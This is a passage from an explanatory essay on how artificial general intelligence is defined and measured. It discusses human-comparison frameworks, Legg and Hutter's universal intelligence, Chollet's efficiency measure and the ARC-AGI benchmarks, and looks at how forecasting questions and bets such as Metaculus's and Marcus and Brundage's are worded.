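The scores described so far all depend on a comparison with people, but Majumdar argues in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) that "human-level intelligence" isn't a definite standard. People differ greatly in ability, education, culture and the tools they have. There is also no agreed list of tasks for comparing them, or agreed way to combine the results.

The three frameworks support this argument because each uses a different standard. Suppose the task is to draft a contract. Morris and colleagues would compare the machine with people who can draft contracts, most of whom are lawyers. Burnell and colleagues would compare it with adults who finished secondary school, few of whom have drafted one. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably leave the task out as a specialist skill. Their "well-educated adult" is also more capable than an average graduate, since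 a score of 100% requires mastery of all ten domains.

Majumdar proposes treating generality as relative. Anyone who claims that a system is an AGI has to specify the kinds of task, how often each kind comes up, how to score them, and what resources the system may use. Changing how often each kind comes up can change which of two systems scores higher. For example, suppose one system succeeds at 90% of language tasks and 30% of visual ones, while another succeeds at 60% of each. The first system scores higher overall if 70% of the tasks involve language (72% to 60%), but lower if only 30% do (48% to 60%).

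He also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop qualifying. This is a serious problem for a system that only just qualifies, but less of one for a system well above the threshold if the criterion is an average success rate, because replacing 1% of the tasks can't lower that average by more than one percentage point.

Majumdar's other objection is that people aren't general either, since they fail at long calculations that are easy for a computer. This counts against a definition that requires success at everything, but it doesn't show that comparing machines with people is pointless. Nobody is fit for every sport, but doctors can still usefully compare a person's fitness with that of others the same age, as long as they say which group they used. The proposal for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" drops the comparison with people and uses adaptation instead.

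A claim of human-level ability needs a named group of people, their actual results, and a list of tasks. Burnell and colleagues ask for all three in their protocol. GPT-5's score of 57% is a weaker comparison with people because it is based on descriptions of what an educated adult should be able to do, and no single group of people took all the tests.

### Tests that measure something else in a machine

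Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test in which a person chooses the pattern missing from a grid. Almost everyone who takes it can see the patterns clearly, so their scores mainly reflect how well they find the rule the patterns follow.

Machines may fail for a different reason. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models did worse than most people on puzzles shown as pictures, but scored 15 to 40 points higher, and better than most people, when they read the same puzzles described in words. The picture version was largely testing their sight. Similarly, when an engineer enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, models' scores fell sharply, though a person would hardly notice the difference.

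Reading tests can also mislead when used to compare language models with people. A person has to see letters before understanding a sentence, whereas a language model receives text as tokens, not letter by letter. GPT-4 could write a good essay but scored zero on questions about single letters, such as which one is missing from "do_r". That score would suggest that a child couldn't read, but GPT-4 failed largely because it received the text as tokens.

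A list of abilities is meant to show which ability a system lacks, so the cause of a failure matters. Presenting each problem in several forms, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, helps identify the cause. If a model solves a puzzle in words but fails it in pictures, the judge should lower its score for vision, not reasoning. The cause doesn't matter to a user who only wants to predict what the system can do, because a machine that can't read a diagram it needs will fail the task however well it reasons.

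### Is there a general factor in machines?

A single score would make more sense if all of a system's abilities rose and fell together. People's abilities do, to some extent. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even ones that seemed unrelated. He proposed that one underlying factor, which he called *g*, explained this. A single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences in people's scores, although psychologists still disagree about whether it is a real mental capacity or only a statistical summary.

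In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for a similar factor in machines by treating language models like test-takers. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, though 58% of the possible scores were missing. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairs were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. On five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, programming and advanced science, one factor explained 90% of the differences between the 19 models with complete results.

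The 90% is partly due to new models being better than old ones at nearly everything, which makes any two benchmarks seem related if the sample includes both old and new models. When Krakauer adjusted for steady improvement over time, the figure fell to 77%, which is still higher than in people. Companies also train their models on similar data and aim for high scores on the same benchmarks, whereas people aren't designed to do well on a particular set of tests.

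The "rise and fall" in his title comes from comparing models within shorter periods, using four of the benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Differences explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer links the fall to the arrival of reasoning models, which improved more on some benchmarks than on others. This is plausible, but with four models in the last period, one unusual model could change the figure a lot. When he instead added the models one by one to a growing pool, the figure stayed above 90%. He accepts that many of his results are only descriptive until there is more data.

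#### Why a strong factor doesn't justify a single score

Suppose three models score 30%, 60% and 90% in mathematics, and 10%, 20% and 30% in vision. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so a single number is enough to rank the models. But the best model still scores three times as high in mathematics as in vision, and you can't tell that from the single number. A general factor shows that models which are better at one thing tend to be better at another, not that any model is equally good at both.

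A weakness that every model shares can't appear in the factor. If all models score zero on a test, its scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on other tests. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for long-term memory storage. Krakauer's benchmarks also don't cover hearing, or memory over several days, which was GPT-5's largest gap.

The factor may not be intelligence, either. Krakauer describes an earlier study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in which one factor explained about 66% of the differences. They preferred to call this factor "achievement", because the benchmarks mostly test what a model has already learned and they found little evidence of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A single number is therefore a reasonable way to rank models on similar benchmarks, but a poor way to report how close a model is to a person.

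### How well does the comparison with people work?

A wide range of mental abilities is much harder to fake than skill at one kind of task. A wasp or a chess program would score close to zero in most of the ten domains. The main danger is that a system could pass each test separately but be unable to use its abilities together. In theory, a company could build one program for each domain and join them with a menu. The combined system might get a high total score but be unable to watch a film, remember it the next day and discuss it with a friend. Burnell and colleagues include problem solving and social cognition in their list partly to catch such systems. They also recommend testing a system on the real work it will do, because research has not yet shown how much each faculty matters outside the laboratory.

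People with general intelligence can easily fail such tests. A deaf person can't get full marks, and neither can Drexler's imagined expert who is unable to form new memories. A historian who speaks only Mongolian would do badly on Hendrycks and colleagues' examples, which are in English and include questions about American history. If the requirement is to be above the median on all ten faculties, most people will fail, because half are below the median on any one. It would be fairer to require a machine to do no worse on any faculty than, say, the lowest tenth of the people tested, although this would still exclude some disabled people.

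Although this approach is popular, it has produced few measurements. One framework has published scores for two models, and the other has published none. Testing a system on ten abilities and finding a representative sample of adults to take the same tests would be slow and expensive. But much of this work would only need to be done once, since the results from people can be reused for many models as long as the tests stay private.

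Training for the tests is a risk because many are old and familiar. Books and websites explain how to solve matrix puzzles, and a company could easily make a million more for its model to practise on. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions or using similar ones to see whether the score drops. Memory storage is harder to coach. A model can't memorise in advance the answer to a question about what its user said yesterday, so it needs a way to keep new information. A company could add a file of notes to its product, and the score would then depend on whether the judge counts that file as part of the system.

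## Judging by how fast a system learns something new

A company can train a model for almost any test whose questions it can predict. Some researchers therefore judge a system by how quickly it learns something unfamiliar rather than by what it can already do. If one person learns Finnish in six months and another takes six years to reach the same level, a test of their Finnish would not show an important difference between them.

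### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", wanted a measure that would work for anything from a fly to a superhuman machine. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) described intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned that description into an equation.

An environment is anything an agent can interact with, such as a maze or a game of chess. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Nobody explains the goal. The agent has to discover what earns rewards, much as a rat does when a psychologist trains it with food. Its universal intelligence is

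Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in E.

- **π** (pi) is the agent, and **Υ(π)** (upsilon) is its universal intelligence.
- **μ** (mu) is one environment. **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, from 0 to 1.
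- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Σ** means adding up the results for all the environments.

Speed of learning matters because V includes the rewards from the agent's first steps, before it has identified its environment. An agent that is slow to do this misses rewards.

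The weights are necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose them to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but gives 58 next. Most people would call 10 the intelligent answer, and the weights favour agents that think this way.

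#### Two environments

Suppose there are only two environments, one with K = 3 and one with K = 10. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024.

| Agent | Reward when K = 3 | Reward when K = 10 | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9/8 + 0.1/1,024 ≈ 0.113 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5/8 + 1.0/1,024 ≈ 0.063 |

A scores almost twice as high as B, even though B earns more on average and performs perfectly in the more complex environment. Simpler environments also dominate the full sum. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100.

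This measure has some sensible results. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns elsewhere. A simple program that records which actions earned rewards and repeats them would score higher. But success in a hospital ward or a law firm would add almost nothing to an agent's score, because describing either environment would take an enormously long program.

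#### Why nobody can calculate the score

Finding a 500-bit program that describes an environment proves that the environment's complexity is at most 500 bits. To show that it is exactly 500, someone would have to rule out every shorter program. Running them all can't settle this, because some will run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which. K is therefore impossible to compute in general, and so is Υ.

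Legg and Hutter accept this because they were offering a definition, not a test. They suggest replacing K with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. The earlier C-Test used such a measure for letter puzzles. The sequence "a, d, g, j", which continues with m, has a complexity of 9. The sequence "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" alternates between two simpler sequences, so it continues with g, and its complexity is 12. The C-Test only measures prediction, though, so an agent never has to act. Legg and Veness later tried to approximate the full measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

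#### Why the score depends on a choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's equation requires a "reference machine", which is in effect a choice of programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between them. That difference is negligible when K is a billion bits, but it can be large compared with a K of 3 or 10. If the second environment above took 3 bits to describe in another language and the first took 10, B would score about 0.125 and A about 0.013.

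An agent's score can depend heavily on the choice of machine, although Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that on a suitably chosen machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Such a machine gives heavy weight to an environment that stops all rewards forever once an agent does anything. The same method can bring the score of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical perfect agent, close to the minimum.

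Such machines are obviously contrived, but nobody has found a natural machine to use instead. Requiring the machine to be simple doesn't solve the problem, because measuring its simplicity requires choosing another machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights, although it supports judging decisions across many environments. Universal intelligence is a clear account of what breadth could mean, but two judges using different reference machines could rank the same agents in opposite orders.

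### Chollet's measure

Legg and Hutter score an agent by the rewards it earns, regardless of how it earns them. A giant table of prepared answers would therefore score as well as a quick learner that took the same actions. Chollet objects in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a developer can give a system skill at any known task without making it more intelligent.

Developers can make a system skilled by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by giving it more practice. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good response, and look up the closest match as it plays. With enough examples it could play superbly, but it would have to start again for the next game.

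Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its starting knowledge and its experience into new skills. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

- **Skill** is how well the system ends up doing the task.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far the final test differs from the practice, from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the simplest program that would have been perfect in practice also does well enough in the test.
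- **Priors** are the share of a solution that the system contained before it began.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information it receives while learning. If a system fails to absorb a lesson, the same lesson counts again next time, so slow learners accumulate more experience.

The overall score is an average over a chosen set of tasks, with more weight on the ones people value more.

Suppose two systems learn a card game and both reach a skill of 0.8, so a tournament between them would probably end in a draw. The generalisation difficulty is 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first system needs experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8. The second needs experience of 1.4, so it scores 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.4) = 0.25.

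This answers the objection that skill can come from built-in knowledge or extensive training data rather than intelligence, but it doesn't make intelligence any easier to calculate. Chollet defines difficulty, priors and experience by the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can compute in general.

Someone also has to choose the tasks, which Chollet thinks is unavoidable because even human intelligence is specialised. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when psychologists ask for the longest route, people do worse than the very simple rule of going to the farthest point each time. Chollet would therefore test machines on the kinds of task that people can learn, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that didn't favour any species. Chollet's choice seems better for deciding whether a machine is an AGI, since the term has always involved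 a comparison with people.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet's practical answer was a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. It is designed to make priors and experience roughly equal for everyone rather than to measure them. The puzzles require only basic ideas that children have very early, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the solver sees only a few examples of it.

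#### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

An ARC-AGI-1 task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In one task, the first grid of each pair has a red shape and a blue shape set apart. In the second, the red shape has moved to touch the blue one. The solver gets a new first grid and has to draw its second grid exactly. People take about 30 seconds on average, according to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

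The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the best entry reached 53.5% using test-time training, in which a model keeps training on the examples in the puzzle it is solving. Making language models larger had helped very little, but OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason before they answer, did much better.

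ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the same format but required solvers to combine several rules. A task might include a key in which each colour stands for a number of holes, so the solver must count the holes in each shape before colouring it. People take about five minutes on average. That year's competition winner scored 24%. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize result that the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

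#### ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the player has to find the information instead of receiving it in examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the first major change of format since 2019. Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

A simple game of this kind might show a small square in a maze and two symbols that don't match. The keys move the square. Crossing a certain tile rotates one symbol, and a gap opens in the wall once the two match. The player has to work out all of this, including that the goal is to get through the gap. Later levels combine the rules in harder ways.

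If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI's score for that level is (h/a)², with a small bonus for beating the person.

| AI's actions on a level that takes a person 10 | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |

ARC Prize stops an attempt at five times the human number of actions. Later levels count for more. Suppose an agent matches people on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions as they do on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%.

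At the release, no leading model reached 1%. Scores with the standard harness then rose very quickly.

| Date | Model | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 0.1% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

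The figure for Fable 5.2 comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, while Faisal gives 81.2%. Several scores are close to 100% with harnesses that preserve the models' reasoning.

#### What the comparison with people means

ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize could keep it if at least two of them finished every level. Many games had six or more successful players, but the claim doesn't mean that a typical person can finish them all. The human action count for each level also comes only from people who completed it. A model that scores 100% has therefore matched a fairly ordinary successful player, a higher standard than matching an ordinary person.

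Only actions in the game count against a model. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model can think for any length of time between moves without losing points. The score therefore measures how much a system learns from each action, not how quickly or cheaply it learns. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC puzzles could differ more than a thousandfold in cost efficiency.

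Researchers also disagree about what the games test. ARC Prize intended them to test reasoning and says perception isn't what holds models back, because Claude Opus 4.6 could play one game almost perfectly with a hand-made harness. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception matters more than planning. ARC Prize's example shows that a model can handle the format when someone supplies a strategy, but not that it perceives an unfamiliar game as clearly as a person does. A low score could therefore still come from poor perception.

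### When a test of learning is saturated

According to AGI Society, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, presumably with the adapter. ARC Prize had said that a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 by matching human efficiency on games it had never seen, but it warns that saturating the benchmark is not proof of AGI.

The warning came before any machine had passed the test. ARC Prize's paper, published when the best score was 0.5%, describes the series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people, and ARC Prize expects each version to need a replacement. A saturated version shows that one gap has closed. On this view, AGI arrives when repeated attempts to invent tasks that are easy for humans to learn but hard for machines fail, so no single score can show that it has arrived.

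The games are also short. ARC Prize designed them to take a person no more than about 20 minutes, while learning to be a nurse or an electrician takes years. A system could learn every game efficiently and still be unable to build up skill over several months. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on the games with the adapter but fully completed only 34.2% of the professional projects in Agents' Last Exam.

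*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet raised a similar concern in 2019, when he listed among the weaknesses of his own puzzles that nobody had established that success on them predicted success at anything else. He speculated that a machine with human-level results on them could learn a wide range of useful tasks from a few demonstrations, but said this might be completely wrong.

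The scale also gives such a small bonus for beating people that a model learning twice as fast as a person scores about the same as one that is slightly faster. Once models reach the top of the scale, the benchmark can't show whether they are still improving. Removing the cap on scores would help with that, but researchers would still need new kinds of task to test whether models learn other things as quickly.

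### Adaptation with limited resources

Other researchers define intelligence by adaptation without proposing a particular test. Xu quotes the AI researcher Pei Wang's well-known definition of intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while having insufficient knowledge and resources. Xu replaces "insufficient" with "limited" so that ordinary machine learning still counts as intelligence. For general intelligence, he adds that the environment must be open, which makes his definition nearly the same as Wang's.

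The condition about resources excludes AIXI, Legg and Hutter's perfect agent. AIXI would consider every possible future in every environment that fits what it has seen, which no real computer could do. Xu considers dealing with limited memory and time part of intelligence. For example, a system that can't store everything has to decide what to forget, which AIXI never has to do.

Xu also concludes that typical machine-learning systems show intelligence while they are training but not afterwards, when they only apply what they learned. Taken literally, this would put a trained language model in the same class as a calculator. But a model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game and then plays it well has adapted, even though its internal numbers stay the same. Whether this counts as intelligence depends on how long the learning lasts. A model that has to start from nothing the next day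 has adapted much less than a person would.

These definitions are hard to apply because they set no minimum. Xu accepts that even a microbe may be intelligent if it can learn. He also requires an AGI to satisfy "certain principles", but doesn't specify them because researchers disagree about what they are.

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett also understands intelligence as adaptation, and describes AGI as an artificial scientist. A scientist has to choose what to investigate and then learn from experiments, so the description includes setting goals as well as reaching them.

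### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, want to give up the term AGI. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), they propose aiming for a system that can learn to exceed people at any important task people do, and can also learn useful tasks people can't do. They would judge the system by how fast it learns these skills, which it doesn't need to have at the start.

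Goldfeder and colleagues mainly argue that human intelligence isn't general. People seem general to themselves because they rarely notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player in history, is good at chess only compared with other people, since ordinary computers beat him easily. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore call it inconsistent to define "general" intelligence by human abilities.

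Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that no brain has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people can't learn everything, but AGI only requires abilities that are broad compared with a narrow program's.

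Goldfeder and colleagues also reject universal intelligence as unachievable, citing the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats any other on average if every possible problem is equally likely. Legg and Hutter had already answered this objection in 2007 by giving simpler environments more weight. Goldfeder and colleagues argue more convincingly that a system with finite resources can't do well at everything. But universal intelligence is a scale, so an agent can have more of it than another without being good at everything.

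Their own proposal avoids some problems with testing a fixed list of skills. A judge can give a system a new task and time how long it takes to outperform people. However, someone still has to decide which tasks are "important", just as someone has to decide which work is economically valuable under OpenAI's definition. The judge also has time to test only a few tasks, and has to assume that the system would learn the others too.

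### The 1911 test

Hassabis has proposed a test that would suit Bennett's artificial scientist. According to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (2026), he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

By 1911, much of the material needed for general relativity existed. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, mathematicians had studied curved spaces for decades, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. Einstein still took until 1915 to complete the theory, with help from a mathematician friend. A machine that developed general relativity from the same material would have gone far beyond its training.

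The test directly addresses the problem of skill gained from training examples, since developers can't supply examples of a theory that isn't in the data. But keeping the theory out of the data would be difficult. A scanned book from 1905 may have a modern introduction, and a misdated document could give away the answer. The developers also know which theory the system is supposed to find. Someone who asks it whether gravity might be a property of space has already done some of Einstein's work, and someone who runs it a million times can pick out the one promising reply.

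A failure would be hard to interpret too, although a pass would be strong evidence of scientific ability. Far less text survives from before 1911 than current models train on, so the system might fail because it never learned to reason well, or even to read well. Almost everyone alive in 1911 would also have failed, so a failure would be little evidence about general intelligence.

Using several cut-off years and several discoveries would make the test more reliable, especially if the judges kept their choices secret. Testing a system on an unsolved problem also keeps the answer out of its training data. AGI Society notes that OpenAI has disclosed an internal model's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But the model could draw on everything published since 1911, including many failed attempts at the problem, so even a correct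 proof reveals less about how much it can learn from limited data.

### How far to trust speed of learning

A system without general intelligence can do well on a test of learning if all the tasks are of one kind. For example, a program might learn any grid game in a few moves but be unable to learn a language. A program can even beat the public ARC-AGI-3 games without learning anything. ARC Prize has released one that scores 100% on them by replaying moves that people made, which is why ARC Prize never ranks models on those games.

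Generally intelligent people can also fail. Up to eight of the ten people who tried an ARC-AGI-3 game may not have finished it. A careful player who explores every corner before trying to win could take twice as many actions as others and score 25%, despite understanding the game better. A blind person couldn't play from the screen. People often learn more slowly as they age, but few would say they lose their general intelligence.

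Counting actions is easy, but it measures only the last part of the learning. Before a language model plays its first ARC-AGI-3 game, it has trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Chollet's formula would include whatever part of that training helps with the game, either as priors or as experience. The benchmark leaves it out because nobody can calculate how much it helped. Even a perfect ARC score therefore can't refute Joscha Bach's objection that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to train on the whole internet first.

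Developers can also train for unfamiliar puzzles if the puzzles resemble one another. A company can have a model invent millions of similar tasks, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. ARC Prize believes this happened with the first two versions of its test, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colours for the numbers in the grid, although nobody had mentioned ARC or its colours.

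For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize keeps 110 of its 135 games private and makes them deliberately different from the public ones. This protects the individual games better than their general style, which every developer now knows. A judge who wants to measure learning would do best to commission a few tasks in a completely different format, give them to people and machines for the first time on the same day, and never use them again.

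## Writing a definition that a forecast or contract can be settled by

People who bet on AGI, or sign a contract that depends on it, need a definition that will lead strangers to the same verdict years later, even when one side stands to lose money. The wording matters because forecasts for two descriptions of what sounds like the same machine can be decades apart.

### How far wording moves a forecast

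In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median date was 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the median date was 2116.

Logically, the second date shouldn't be later than the first. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap, because both questions were about what machines could do, whether or not employers used them.

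The order of the questions probably explains part of the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, the researchers considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. The researchers may also have felt that a job is more than its tasks, since a receptionist, for example, might notice that a patient looks pale. The survey predates reasoning models, so its dates are outdated, but the gap still shows that quoting only one of the dates can mislead.

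A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), ran in April and May. It describes a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast for such a system was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

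A footnote in the same publication defines AGI differently, as a system that beats "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This definition compares the system with more skilled people, but it has no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation. A contract that included both definitions could lead to a lawsuit over which one applies.

The median date of 2050 is also conditional on most of the survey's panel agreeing, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. Interpolating between the experts' conditional dates of 2050 for a 50% chance and 2065 for a 75% chance puts that at roughly 2057.

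The same experts also forecast METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. They expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Less than three weeks later, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. Because the question was precise, readers could soon see that the forecast was probably too slow, whereas nobody can check the 2050 date for years. That date may be too late as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that experts had expected too little and superforecasters even less.

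Some forecasters don't define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual *State of AI Report*, and the last of its nine predictions for the coming year is simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) asks in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* how anyone will score it. Benaich grades his old predictions and requires every condition in a prediction to come true, not just the easiest, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check.

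### Metaculus's two questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus has two well-known questions about AGI, usually called the weak and strong questions. Both require a single, unified system to pass four tests. The dates below are from the second half of 2026.

| | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize | Pass a two-hour test with text, images and audio, against judges who try to expose the machine |
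| Knowledge or language | Work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to (the Winograd test) | Average at least 90% on exam questions from many subjects |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics exam | Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions |
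| Median forecast | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Middle half of the forecast | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Metaculus reports that about 1,800 people had made forecasts on the weak question and 1,900 on the strong one. The strong forecast has moved quickly. The estimate was still September 2032 in a March 2026 copy of the page kept by Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

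In February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick argued that AI had passed three of the four weak tests, leaving only the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited the conversation test to GPT-4.5, the pronoun test to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, but the rules require one system to pass them all. AGI Society makes the same distinction, warning that abilities shown by several AI systems don't all belong to GPT-6 Astra. A newer model could very likely repeat what GPT-3 did, though, so meeting the requirement may only take running all the tests on one system.

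The SAT rule is a harder problem. It allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, and the data for a model trained on much of the internet almost certainly includes more. Such a model could answer every question correctly and still fail this requirement. The September 2027 forecast is therefore partly a prediction about when someone will run the tests and how strictly Metaculus will apply its rules.

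Metaculus's strong question relies less on old exams but more on discretion. One successful conversation is enough if the administrators think the test was well designed. Assembling one car is enough to meet the robotics requirement, so a system that usually fails at assembly could still meet it.

Forecasters disagree about whether passing all four tests would show general intelligence. Defenders of the questions argue that any single system that can do such different things will be able to do many others. Critics reply that such a system might still be unable to replace an office worker. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small play-money market, raises the possibility that a rigid model could pass without being able to create new capabilities for itself. Its traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%. But the market's creator will settle it by whether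 they feel comfortable calling the system that passes AGI, which is a much vaguer criterion than the Metaculus rules.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage wrote a definition together, though they disagreed about AI's prospects. Marcus is a scientist and a well-known critic of generative AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

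| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; understand a new novel; write an accurate short biography or obituary; learn a new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write a persuasive legal brief without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write a Pulitzer-calibre book; write an Oscar-calibre screenplay; make a Nobel-calibre discovery; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

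Without the book, the screenplay and the discovery, only seven tasks remain, which is too few to win. A winning AI therefore has to do at least one of those three, which very few people ever manage. Success would be strong evidence of general ability, as Marcus and Brundage agree, but failure would be almost no evidence against it.

The two parties handled several practical problems well. They chose a panel of judges that both accept. Ten completely separate systems don't count, though some tailoring to each task is allowed. The judges also decide whether a task is feasible with modest resources, for example a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so that AI doesn't fail a task such as writing a screenplay merely because nobody tried it. The weakness is loose wording such as "Oscar-caliber". The mathematics task was also loose until they narrowed it to 20 suitable papers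 from different fields, all of which the AI must convert.

If AI can do eight tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus picks. At these ten-to-one odds, Brundage needs a 10/11 chance of winning, or about 91%, to break even on average. Early forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance, but only 54 people took part and the figure dates from early 2025. Marcus also made a narrower forecast, quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

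### Minimal AGI

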